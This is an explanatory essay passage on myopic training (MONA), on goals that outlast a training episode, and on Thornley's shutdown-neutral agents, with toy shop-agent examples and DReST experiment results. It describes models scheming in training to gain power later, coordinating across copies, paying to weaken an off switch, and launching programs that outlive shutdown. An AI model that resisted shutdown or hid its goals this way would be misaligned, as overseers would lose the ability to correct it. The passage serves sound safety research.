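*MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* compares myopic training with how language models learn to write. They are trained to predict one word or word fragment at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs because the text they imitate comes from people who plan. A model that learns to pay refunds may similarly come to value loyal customers in general. It could then pursue their loyalty in ways no overseer has rated.

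The post also considers an agent that reasons about its own future and takes an action that commits its later selves to its present goal. Myopic training doesn't reward this behavior, but it may not remove it from a model that already reasons this way. The post credits much of this concern to Richard Ngo's *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020).

Copies of an agent might also coordinate without being rewarded for it. Suppose the shop restarts its agent every morning, and each copy cares only about that day's profit. Today's copy may believe that yesterday's copy reasoned exactly as it does. It could then treat its own decision to pay a refund as evidence that yesterday's copy also paid, which would mean more customers today. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger discuss this kind of coordination in *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021). The agent would have to make decisions in an unusual way, since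 paying today can't change what happened yesterday.

Developers can also reintroduce a long horizon by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied learners with a gamma of 0 whose actions affected their own later rewards. When an outer process repeatedly copied the most successful learners, some learned to sacrifice immediate reward for later gains.

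The shop could make this mistake by training ten short-sighted agents and keeping the one with the highest profit each quarter. If the customers stay, paying a 20-dollar refund at a random point in a 90-day quarter gains 24.50 dollars on average by the end of the quarter. The selection therefore favours agents that happen to pay refunds, although no agent's training rewards it for what happens tomorrow. That result is welcome here, but selection would also favour a profitable trick. Krueger and colleagues suggested moving learners between environments so that they don't benefit from the later effects of their own actions.

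### Goals that outlast the episode

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* examines whether a model could acquire goals that extend beyond the period its training rewards. One argument that it could is that goals have no time limit by default. A model that learns to care about loyal customers would need to learn separately to care only until the current complaint closes, and training may never teach it that. A long-range goal that doesn't hurt performance during the episode, such as being polite so that the customer returns next year, earns the same reward as a short-range one.

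Training works against a goal that extends beyond the episode when pursuing that goal lowers reward. A model that gives up 20 dollars within the episode for a gain afterwards scores lower, and training makes that choice less likely. Developers can look for these trade-offs and train on them. This is harder if the model understands that it is in training and behaves well to protect its goal, because it then earns full reward and training does not work against the goal.

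It is less clear how training would produce such a model. Training changes a model in small steps, and a slightly longer-range goal may bring no benefit until the model also sees why it should play along. A model that wants only reward within the episode can score just as well without a long-range goal. On the other hand, many long-range goals would give a model a reason to play along, so training has many ways to arrive at one. In 2023, Carlsmith gave a personal estimate of roughly 25 percent for the probability that standard methods would make an advanced, goal-directed model play along in training in order to gain power later.

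MONA changes what training rewards, so it doesn't settle this dispute, which is about what a model learns from those rewards. *MONA Three Month Later* acknowledges that the method doesn't directly address a model that learns the wrong goal. MONA might help indirectly by giving models less reason to hide their reasoning, which would make them easier to monitor.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

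The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes keeping the agent's long-term planning and removing only its interest in how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the agent should prefer one run to another only if both have the same length. The shop's agent would prefer a profitable 30-day run to an unprofitable one, and likewise for 90-day runs. It would choose at random between a 30-day run and a 90-day run.

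Thornley's proposal requires more than ordinary indifference. An agent that was exactly indifferent between a shorter and a longer run would prefer the longer one if it came with one extra dollar. Under the proposal, the agent keeps choosing at random however much better one of the runs becomes.

With some further conditions, such an agent should never pay to change its chances of a longer run. Suppose the shop's agent can spend 100 dollars to weaken its off switch:

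| Choice | Profit if the run ends on day 30 | Profit if it ends on day 90 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | $1,000 (50% chance) | $3,000 (50% chance) | $2,000 |
| Weaken the switch | $900 (1% chance) | $2,900 (99% chance) | $2,880 |

An agent that maximises expected profit weakens the switch. But Thornley's agent compares profits separately for each length. Weakening the switch would cost it 100 dollars at either length, so it leaves the switch alone.

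The agent can still work for results that last beyond its run. If the shop adds the terminal value of 99 dollars for each customer who remains at the end of a run, paying the refund gains 79 dollars on average, whether the run ends on day 30 or day 90. The agent therefore pays the refund, and it doesn't need to keep running to get the credit.

To train such agents, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use a reward called DReST. The agent completes several runs in a row, and its reward shrinks when it repeats a length it has already chosen. It can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Suppose there are two runs, each worth 1 point, and a repeat reduces the second reward to 0.9. If the agent chooses the short run with probability $p$, its expected total is

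$$2 - 0.1\,\big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big).$$

Always choosing the same length gives 1.9 points, while choosing each length half the time gives 1.95, the highest possible. The reward also measures success relative to the length of the run, so a long run doesn't get a higher reward just because the agent has more time.

Thornley et al. (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, found that simple agents in small grids learned both to choose lengths at random and to pursue their goals well within each length. Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and language models. They then gave the language models a different kind of choice, in which a model could pay to influence when its shutdown happened. The results for versions of Qwen and Llama were:

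| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where this was the most likely choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Cullen and colleagues call this early evidence that the method could work for more advanced agents. The second row looks much better than the first, but in theory the average probability should be zero. A model that leaves the switch alone 70 percent of the time and interferes 30 percent of the time would look perfect in the second row. The training may have taught the models to randomise in general, even over a choice they should always reject. (Another version of the authors' post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, lists a different set of models, so these figures may not be final.)

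Another objection is that someone could exploit the agent's lack of preference between runs of different lengths. Suppose it has a 30-day run worth 1,000 dollars. It may swap that for a 90-day run, and then swap the 90-day run for a 30-day run worth 900 dollars. It would lose 100 dollars through two swaps that it had no reason to refuse. An agent could avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, like the precommitted agent that bought a gym membership and then exercised. Developers would have to train it to do that as well.

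Neutrality about length also has a drawback for the owner. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that Cullen and colleagues measure performance relative to the length of a run. An agent can therefore get a perfect score while ending half its runs on day 30, even if the shop would earn three times as much by day 90. The owner can avoid this by setting the length herself. The agent would also have no reason to spend 5 dollars on a backup battery whose only use is to keep it running during a power cut, so she would have to order the battery or reward the agent for buying it.

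Under the proposal, the agent's other goals can still be bad. An agent that pursues profit by any means can still cheat suppliers in every run, long or short. It might also set up a second program that keeps running after the agent is shut down. Neutrality alone would not rule this out, because the second program would not change the length of the agent's own run.
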